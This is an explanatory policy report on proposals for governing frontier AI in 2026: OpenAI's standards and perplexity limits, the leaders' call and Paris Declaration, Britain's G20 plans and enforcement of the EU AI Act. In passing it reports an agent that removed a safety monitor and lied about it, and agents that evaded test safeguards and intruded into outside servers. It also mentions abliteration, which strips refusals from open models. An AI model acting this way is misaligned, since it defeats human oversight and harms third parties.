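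OpenAI gives three reasons for wanting common standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. If every country writes its own rules, test results become hard to compare. A country acting alone can do little about a danger that crosses borders. Technical expertise is also spread unevenly, so many governments would struggle to write good tests themselves.

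CAISI and national industry bodies would run the work and consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. The plan's main limit is that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Each government would decide whether to write the standards into law. Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national rules, which could draw on the standards.

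OpenAI published the paper two days before Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council and three days before Xi Jinping was due at the White House. In the same week, a group of leaders separately called for control of frontier models.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in May OpenAI backed a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. Its federal blueprint of 2 June focused on the United States. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes the blueprint's request that CAISI "treat RSI as an urgent priority" and develop standards for outside assessments, so that policymakers could track progress in recursive self-improvement.

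Later in June, the heads of AI companies presented at the G7 summit in Évian, France. The G7 is a group of rich democracies that does not include China. Five of the ten countries on OpenAI's September list of partners are members.

In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum of government representatives and independent experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would agree on standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but he left open how the forum's rules would be enforced.

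American companies already sell their models in most of the world, so the offer of access would only give governments a reason to accept rules they disliked if someone could withhold the models from countries that broke the rules. Allies would probably resent that condition as much as rivals would.

*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 15 July 2026) presented the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a US-led global framework. The September proposal is more modest than Altman's forum. It could start sooner because it would use existing institutes and wouldn't ask any government to give up authority.

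### The network of national institutes

OpenAI would build on AI institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It also cites the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which CAISI created in 2024, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

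Governments agreed to cooperate in this way at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were the United States, eight of the countries on OpenAI's list and the European Union. OpenAI's list adds Germany and India but leaves out the EU as a body, although EU law already binds developers of general-purpose models. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, after the American and British institutes dropped "safety" from their own names.

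In a small first joint test, American, British and Singaporean evaluators tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. In a second exercise, evaluators tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese and Swahili, and found that safeguards often worked slightly less well outside English. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The institutes used these exercises mainly to compare testing methods, because small differences in wording or settings can change a model's score.

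That experience would help with OpenAI's plan, but none of the three exercises measured recursive self-improvement. The first two used models that anyone could download, whereas most of the evidence about automated research is in companies' internal records. The network is not based on a treaty and has no right to see those records, and each institute depends on its own government for money and staff.

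### The share of research done by AI

OpenAI wants standards to cover, among other areas, how much autonomous research happens inside a company. Anthropic published a measure of this in September, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings behind the figure.

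Comparing this figure with another company's requires knowing what each is a percentage of. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 tasks in a month and its AI leads 26 of them. If those 26 take two hours each and the others take 20, AI leads only 3% of the work measured in hours. If those 26 take 20 hours each and the others take two, its share is 78%. Neither percentage accounts for the importance of each task, and choosing a new training method in an afternoon might matter more than a month of fixing bugs.

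A standard would also have to define "leads". An AI system might write the code for an experiment that a person designed, design the experiment itself, or choose the research question. Two companies could use different definitions and both report 26%.

Ratings by the company's own models add another source of error. A model may rate a similar model's work too highly. If the company replaces the rater with a newer model, the reported share could change even if the work has not. A standard could reduce these errors by requiring the company to have people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and to keep using the old rater for comparison. An evaluator embedded in the company could check that the sample was random.

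Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would not give the rate of progress. Suppose AI's 26% is a share of research time, the tasks are done one after another, and AI completes its part instantly. The research would then take 74% as long as before, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. With a share of 50% it would go twice as fast, with 90% ten times, and with 95% twenty times. These figures are only a rough guide, because laboratories run many experiments at once and AI might have better ideas than people do. But because speed rises most as AI takes over the last few tasks that still need people, a standard that reacted at 50% and again at 95% could miss most of the acceleration.

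Regulators would therefore need a separate measure of progress. For example, they could track each quarter how much computing power a company needs to reach the same score, an amount that falls as the company's methods improve. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit capability growth itself. OpenAI's September standards would supply only the measurements, and a government would have to set any limits.

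### Human decisions and incidents

OpenAI also wants a standard to specify which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. Changing a safety monitor could be one such process. In October, OpenAI said that an agent using GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If every change to a monitor needed a person's approval, any change an agent made without it would count as an incident.

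OpenAI proposes common severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents, along with secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could exchange warnings, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. A severity scale based on deaths or financial damage would rate the removal of the monitor close to zero. A better scale would also account for which controls the system got past and whether it concealed what it had done. OpenAI seems to accept part of this, because it asked Congress to require written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

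### Perplexity as a common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to decide when developers should stop and wait. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he recommends measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token, given all the earlier ones)

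where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gave it a probability of 1 would score zero. Perplexity itself is e raised to this number, if the logarithms are natural ones. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company began to get solutions to open problems in mathematics with a model that scored about 0.76, and it expects further "transformative" abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from GPT-3.5 to that range would lower perplexity from 2.7 to about 2, which looks small for such a large change in what the models can do.

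Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring improves, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

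Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates to 30 November. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The limits would apply even to a system that did what its makers intended, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Altman and Brockman complain that it bore the burden of doing so without knowing whether competitors had comparable standards.

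Requiring a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it builds its next model goes well beyond the September paper, which ruled out approval requirements. The rule would amount to an approval requirement if a government or another body judged the safeguards, and to a voluntary commitment if the developer judged them itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI left open both enforcement and the role of governments.

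Perplexity has two advantages as a measure. Models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years, but OpenAI has used perplexity since its early models. It also reflects both better methods and more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such metric. He quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who doubts that it is exactly right for pacing development but finds it much better than computing power alone.

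Results from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code, so outsiders can't check the numbers. A model trained on more code would do better on that text without being more capable in general. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so evaluators would have to convert the scores to a common unit, such as the average per character. A national institute could solve much of this by keeping a secret test text and having every developer run its model on it under supervision.

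It could not solve another weakness that Pachocki acknowledges. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stop just short of the limit, then keep improving the model through later training. He would therefore use perplexity alongside other measurements, but adding measurements leaves more room to dispute whether a model has exceeded the limit. The standard would also need a numerical measure of "monitorability", perhaps the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that a monitor catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

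### The case for American leadership

OpenAI calls the United States "well positioned to lead" because it is at the forefront of AI development and has great influence in finance, trade, defence and technology. According to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*, the company warns that otherwise a fragmented system will form around America. There is also a practical argument for US leadership, since the developers of the most capable models are mostly American and standards for automated research would be of little use without their records and engineers.

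Hosting the leading AI companies doesn't make a government a good convener. OpenAI's plan asks foreign institutes to follow CAISI, but the US government restricts what CAISI may tell them. Conner asks whether the unpublished federal framework will stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, those institutes would also be writing standards for models they couldn't examine. If developers can still share their models, UK AISI could do much of the technical work.

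OpenAI has not been consistent about China. It accepted Chinese membership of the body it backed in May, but China is not among the countries it named in September. *Keeping America out in front on AI* advocates sharing evaluations among "democracies and like-minded nations". Some caution about sharing tests is reasonable, but a capability limit that Chinese developers ignored would reduce American companies' lead, and OpenAI itself argues that no country can manage these risks alone.

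The countries could share definitions, severity levels and ways of counting automated research without sharing weapons tests, which reveal far more. American and Chinese experts already write less sensitive AI standards together in a committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. An American organisation provides the committee's secretariat.

### A developer's yardstick, without penalties

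OpenAI has proposed the measure, what the first threshold would cover, and the test data on which the current figures depend. It might believe in all three and still prefer a limit that suited its own models. No other developer had agreed to Pachocki's proposal when The Vanguard USA reported on it. In OpenAI's favour, publishing its perplexity scores gave competitors useful information, and the September paper says standards should favour no company, country or business model. The simplest protection would be for the national institutes to choose the test text and thresholds after hearing from several developers.

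Compliance is the harder problem. OpenAI points to aviation, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes those standards, and a country that departs from them only has to notify the agency. Much of the pressure to comply comes from individual governments. In 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's regulator did not meet the international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until 2023.

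The United States could close its market to foreign developers that failed to meet the AI standards, much as Hassabis proposes for models that fail his tests. But American developers could still ignore the standards unless Congress passed a law requiring them to comply.

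## The leaders' call for control of frontier models and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and suggested a new United Nations institution for frontier AI. OpenAI proposed standards without mandatory review the same day. Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration, which is longer and more cautious than the leaders' call. Neither text is a treaty, and the United States and China did not sign either one.

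### The three demands of September

Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched the appeal at the United Nations in New York. The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is less than a page long. It cites AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems, as in the summer's intrusions.

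The leaders want companies to develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a company can bind only itself. Testing that is compulsory for every company needs a law, and the leaders who signed did not promise to pass one.

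The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This access would matter to a signatory like Moldova, where citizens can use American models but the government probably couldn't afford an institute like UK AISI to test them.

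Finally, the leaders say UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the statement founds no agency and specifies no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate both. The leaders also did not ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes, although several AI executives had called for one that month.

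### Who stayed out, and why

The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent, so none of the original signatories governed a country where companies build the leading models.

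The governments that did not sign gave little explanation. President Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), and American and Chinese officials were separately discussing a channel for their concerns about AI. The French minister for AI had not commented by 23 September. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* sensibly warns against treating a missing signature as opposition to the idea. France, for example, organised the Paris meeting in November.

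António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the appeal and urged member states to explore the new institution. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he also welcomed a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI about loss of human control. The panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to assess evidence, can't inspect anybody.

The sharpest criticism came from AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the American government could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He expects the threat of prison or fines in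 the billions to end the irresponsible behaviour soon.

He is right about the time. But criminal hacking laws usually require intent, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that an executive meant for an agent to escape from a test. Large fines look more practical. Governments can also negotiate a treaty while enforcing today's laws.

### What inspectors would have to check

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Sam Altman had compared his forum to the same agency in July.

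Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a country without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where. To check this declaration, the agency's inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras, and compare what they find with the country's accounts. The agency assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a first bomb, so inspectors know how much material matters. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

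An AI inspectorate would similarly need a threshold, a declaration from each developer, and a way to check the declarations. A capability threshold is much harder to define than one based on physical weight, because states would also have to agree on how many attempts and tokens each test allows.

Checking a declared model is more feasible. Inspectors could run secret tests on the model and record a hash of its weights. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. After the release, inspectors could compute the hash again to check that customers were getting the model they had tested. They would need some control over the company's computers, because otherwise the company could show them one file and run another. They would also have to repeat the tests after each significant update.

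Finding undeclared models is harder. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they were visiting, and in 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gave them wider access. A large data centre is hard to hide and inspectors can count its chips, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips had been doing, and companies regard those records as trade secrets.

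The nuclear comparison also fails because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so the theft leaves no gap in the accounts as stolen plutonium would. A developer could pass every inspection without knowing that a foreign state had copied its model.

The treaty also does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept inspections, though all five have opened some civilian sites. So the inspectors work mostly in countries that have given up nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the countries that lead the field, and the two most important ones did not sign the appeal.

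Even good inspections don't guarantee that anyone acts on the results. The atomic agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors first caught it cheating. The system also took 17 years to build, from President Eisenhower's proposal for the agency in 1953 to the treaty's entry into force in 1970.

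An AI body would have one advantage over the atomic agency: very few companies build frontier models, while the agency has to cover more than a thousand sites. Two of the three functions the leaders suggested, setting standards and convening states, need no inspectors. If the developer agreed to the test, national institutes could measure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments could meet to discuss it. Such an arrangement would be worth having, but it would be closer to an emergency committee than to the atomic agency.

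### What the Paris signatories promised

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 people, including Altman and Dario Amodei, on 9 November. Many joined by video. Macron said afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). That was an exaggeration, because the United States didn't sign, even though its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

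Macron's office published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It cites the September appeal as part of its groundwork. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which would draw on the existing network of national institutes. The framework would focus particularly on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control.

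Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise ways to shut down or pause models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Including internal use is an improvement, since the summer's intrusions happened at that stage. The limit to models within developers' control excludes copies that people have already downloaded. That probably made it easier for Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs to sign, since open models are important to all three. For open models, developers only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

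The promise on outside testing is much weaker than the September demand. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets UK AISI test its models could keep this promise without doing anything new. The declaration drops mandatory testing and the UN institution. The signatories will instead consider whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents.

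They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository, which could include test results, benchmarking tools and red-teaming protocols. This would let a country without its own institute compare models. But the text does not define "non-sensitive" or specify who would run the repository, and a company could easily decide that its worst results were sensitive. The United States did not sign, so the agreement does not cover CAISI, which the White House told in June to stop publishing its assessments.

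Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The whistleblower channels could be the most useful of these measures, since OpenAI reportedly ignored its staff's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. A government can set up a channel fairly quickly, though protecting whistleblowers from dismissal may need a new law.

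The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" at every stage of a model's life, with independent evaluation. This adds little for now, because few such standards exist for frontier models. It could eventually matter more than the rest of the text, because "recognized" could include voluntary standards. If the British government formally recognised a voluntary standard for testing biological risk, for example, it could argue that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to follow it.

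### Nine governments and nine companies

The two lists of signatories overlap less than one might expect. The table uses the launch list for the September appeal and the Dutch government's list for the Paris Declaration.

| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| September appeal only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
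| Paris Declaration only | Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone |

The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) adds Sakana AI, making ten, but lists only six countries, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The figure of seven companies in some reports seems to come from the French presidency's statement about who attended, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) summarises.

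According to ABC Color, the other leaders at the meeting were those of the eight countries that signed alongside France. So Germany and Singapore may simply not have been there, and they can still sign the declaration.

Google and Meta did not sign. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI are on the Paris list.

Britain signed the 2026 text after refusing, along with the United States, to sign the statement from an earlier AI summit in Paris in February 2025. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning at that summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Britain instead objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The 2026 text is largely about security, which may explain why Britain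 signed it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews (2026). A text with compulsory tests or a UN inspectorate would have left less room for different approaches.

### No thresholds, timetable or sanctions

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration "lacks teeth". The group has campaigned since 2025 for international "red lines" that no developer may cross, and the declaration contains none. Libnanews notes that the French presidency specified no timetable or sanctions.

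A voluntary promise can work without penalties, judging by what happened after the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Nobody could punish a company that failed to, but most of them published a framework, and California has since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The Seoul promise did, however, specify a document and a date, so anyone could see who had broken it. The Paris signatories could easily have set a date for opening their repository, so the lack of a timetable is harder to excuse than the lack of penalties.

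Supporters can reply that the declaration creates a coalition that may grow and a draft that later agreements can use. Macron launched a similar declaration in 2018, the Paris Call on security in cyberspace, which states and companies also signed. The United States joined in 2021 under a new president, but China and Russia never did, and state-sponsored hacking has continued. A coalition can therefore gain a major power and still have little effect on the behaviour it was meant to change.

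The reply about a draft has more support, because the Paris text turned some of September's general demands into more specific promises. But the two strongest proposals, compulsory testing and the UN body, were dropped when France, Japan, Britain and the companies joined. If each new version has to suit a wider group, the final one could be too weak to restrain anybody. For now, the critics are mostly right about the companies, which can keep nearly all their Paris promises without changing what they do.

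### Britain's plan for the G20

The next version is likely to come from Britain, which will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI "at the heart" of Britain's presidency. He wants a "single set of global principles and standards" to provide transparency and access and make sure AI development is safe, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" in a divided world and pointed to the small working groups the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). That role gives Britain some reason not to sign an appeal that Washington and Beijing have both ignored, though Burnham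 doesn't seem to have given that as his reason.

Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists four safeguards: people stay in control of AI systems and can intervene, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage risks, and the public benefits from the technology. The first three closely match the Paris text, which is some evidence that the Paris text is serving as a draft for the compact.

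Burnham cited a letter from UK AISI, which is "highly uncertain" but believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) adds that the institute sees no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham also said AI had assisted a cyberattack that had just taken services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, though investigators had not established who was responsible.

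The financial precedent is better than the nuclear one in some respects. After the 2008 crisis, G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which isn't based on a treaty and can't punish anyone. An international committee of bank supervisors agreed stricter capital rules in 2010, and countries then wrote them into their own laws. This worked because nearly every country already had a banking regulator with legal powers, and because the United States, where the crisis began, wanted an agreement. Few countries have a comparable regulator for frontier AI, although EU law gives the European Commission some of those powers. The American government also wants less regulation.

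A few weeks before the September appeal, G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that favours rules for particular sectors and urges governments not to create new regulatory bodies for AI. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the backing was unanimous, according to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and included China and Russia. Germany, Canada and Australia, all G20 members, then signed the appeal to explore a new international institution. The two texts clearly take different approaches, though the three countries could argue that a body which only sets standards isn't a regulator. G20 leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at their December summit near Miami.

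Britain could get around this problem with technical standards, because existing national authorities can apply them. UK AISI planned to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. If the Paris signatories recognised them, the companies, which had promised strict compliance, would have specific standards to comply with, whatever the rest of the G20 decided.

The compact still needs American and Chinese consent. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* summarises a Politico analysis in which one person familiar with the government's discussions suggested starting with something like a "coalition of the willing". Few people knew what form the compact would take. Politico expected Britain to avoid any big move in Miami, where Burnham takes over the presidency from Trump, and to begin private talks instead. Burnham, however, told the committee that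 the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act.

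## European Union law and China's proposed world AI organisation

Unlike the planned Manchester Compact, the European Union's AI Act already binds American and Chinese developers if they offer models in the EU. The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. China has founded an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai, and in September 2026 China began official talks with the United States about AI.

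### Models with systemic risk

The act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in the EU. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the figure Anthropic later used in its own framework. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests.

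The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. A scientific panel of 60 experts can alert the Commission to a model it has overlooked.

A developer of such a model must test and red-team it, and assess and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. An open licence doesn't remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

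The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and can release the model without waiting for a response from the European Commission, so these requirements do not amount to licensing. The Commission may still disagree with the developer's decision afterwards.

### The Code of Practice

The act describes these duties in a few lines, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that turns them into procedures. The EU published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the act.

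The code's chapter on safety and security covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. Each signatory writes a framework that sets risk levels in advance. It then sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the day of release, that describes the tests and safeguards and explains why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable.

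Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Few organisations can do this work, so for now a developer could plausibly say it found none.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the company learned this five days after the victim had contained the attack, so even a report filed on time would have reached Brussels too late to help.

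OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories that August. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the act, but it has to show in another way that it complies and can expect more questions.

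The code was unpopular with governments and companies on both sides of the Atlantic. The US mission to the EU lobbied against a draft in April 2025. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause much of the act for two years. They included the heads of Airbus and of Mistral, which nevertheless signed the code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents from a developer. If these are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. It can also tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it.

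The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the ceiling would be €1.2 billion. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but none of the models that caused alarm in 2026 qualify for this extension.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. Another set went to more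 than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that the Commission had also written to Chinese companies.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. She suspected that some of the industry's warnings about its own products were marketing, but said in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company should not release a system it calls very dangerous.

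On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, which is a serious weakness in any system that relies on developers to report incidents.

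In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. In November, Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible next step, which suggests that the office had not yet opened one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

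### Escapes from testing, and national security

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the summer's intrusions. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

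This reading makes practical sense, because a European victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but the legal text supports it less clearly. A company puts a model on the market by supplying it to others, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission would have a stronger case if the agent ran on a model that Europeans could already buy, since the duty to reduce risks continues throughout that model's life. A court may have to decide, and until then a developer can argue that its most dangerous experiments are exempt.

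The EU's role is also limited because its treaties leave national security to each member state. The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission can still require tests of whether a model could help someone with weapons, because the act treats dangerous capabilities as a problem of product safety in the EU's single market. But the Commission has no nuclear laboratories or signals intelligence agency of its own, and it can't order a member state's agencies to share what they know.

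The AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate, but it would probably need French experts to judge a model's advice on a nuclear device, and France would decide whether to lend them. In the United States, CAISI can get such help through the TRAINS Taskforce but has no power to make developers cooperate.

### Do EU rules become world rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through global markets. A company that sells in Europe has to meet EU rules, and if a separate European product would cost too much, it applies those rules everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them. For example, the EU required a common charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the port on its new iPhones worldwide in 2023.

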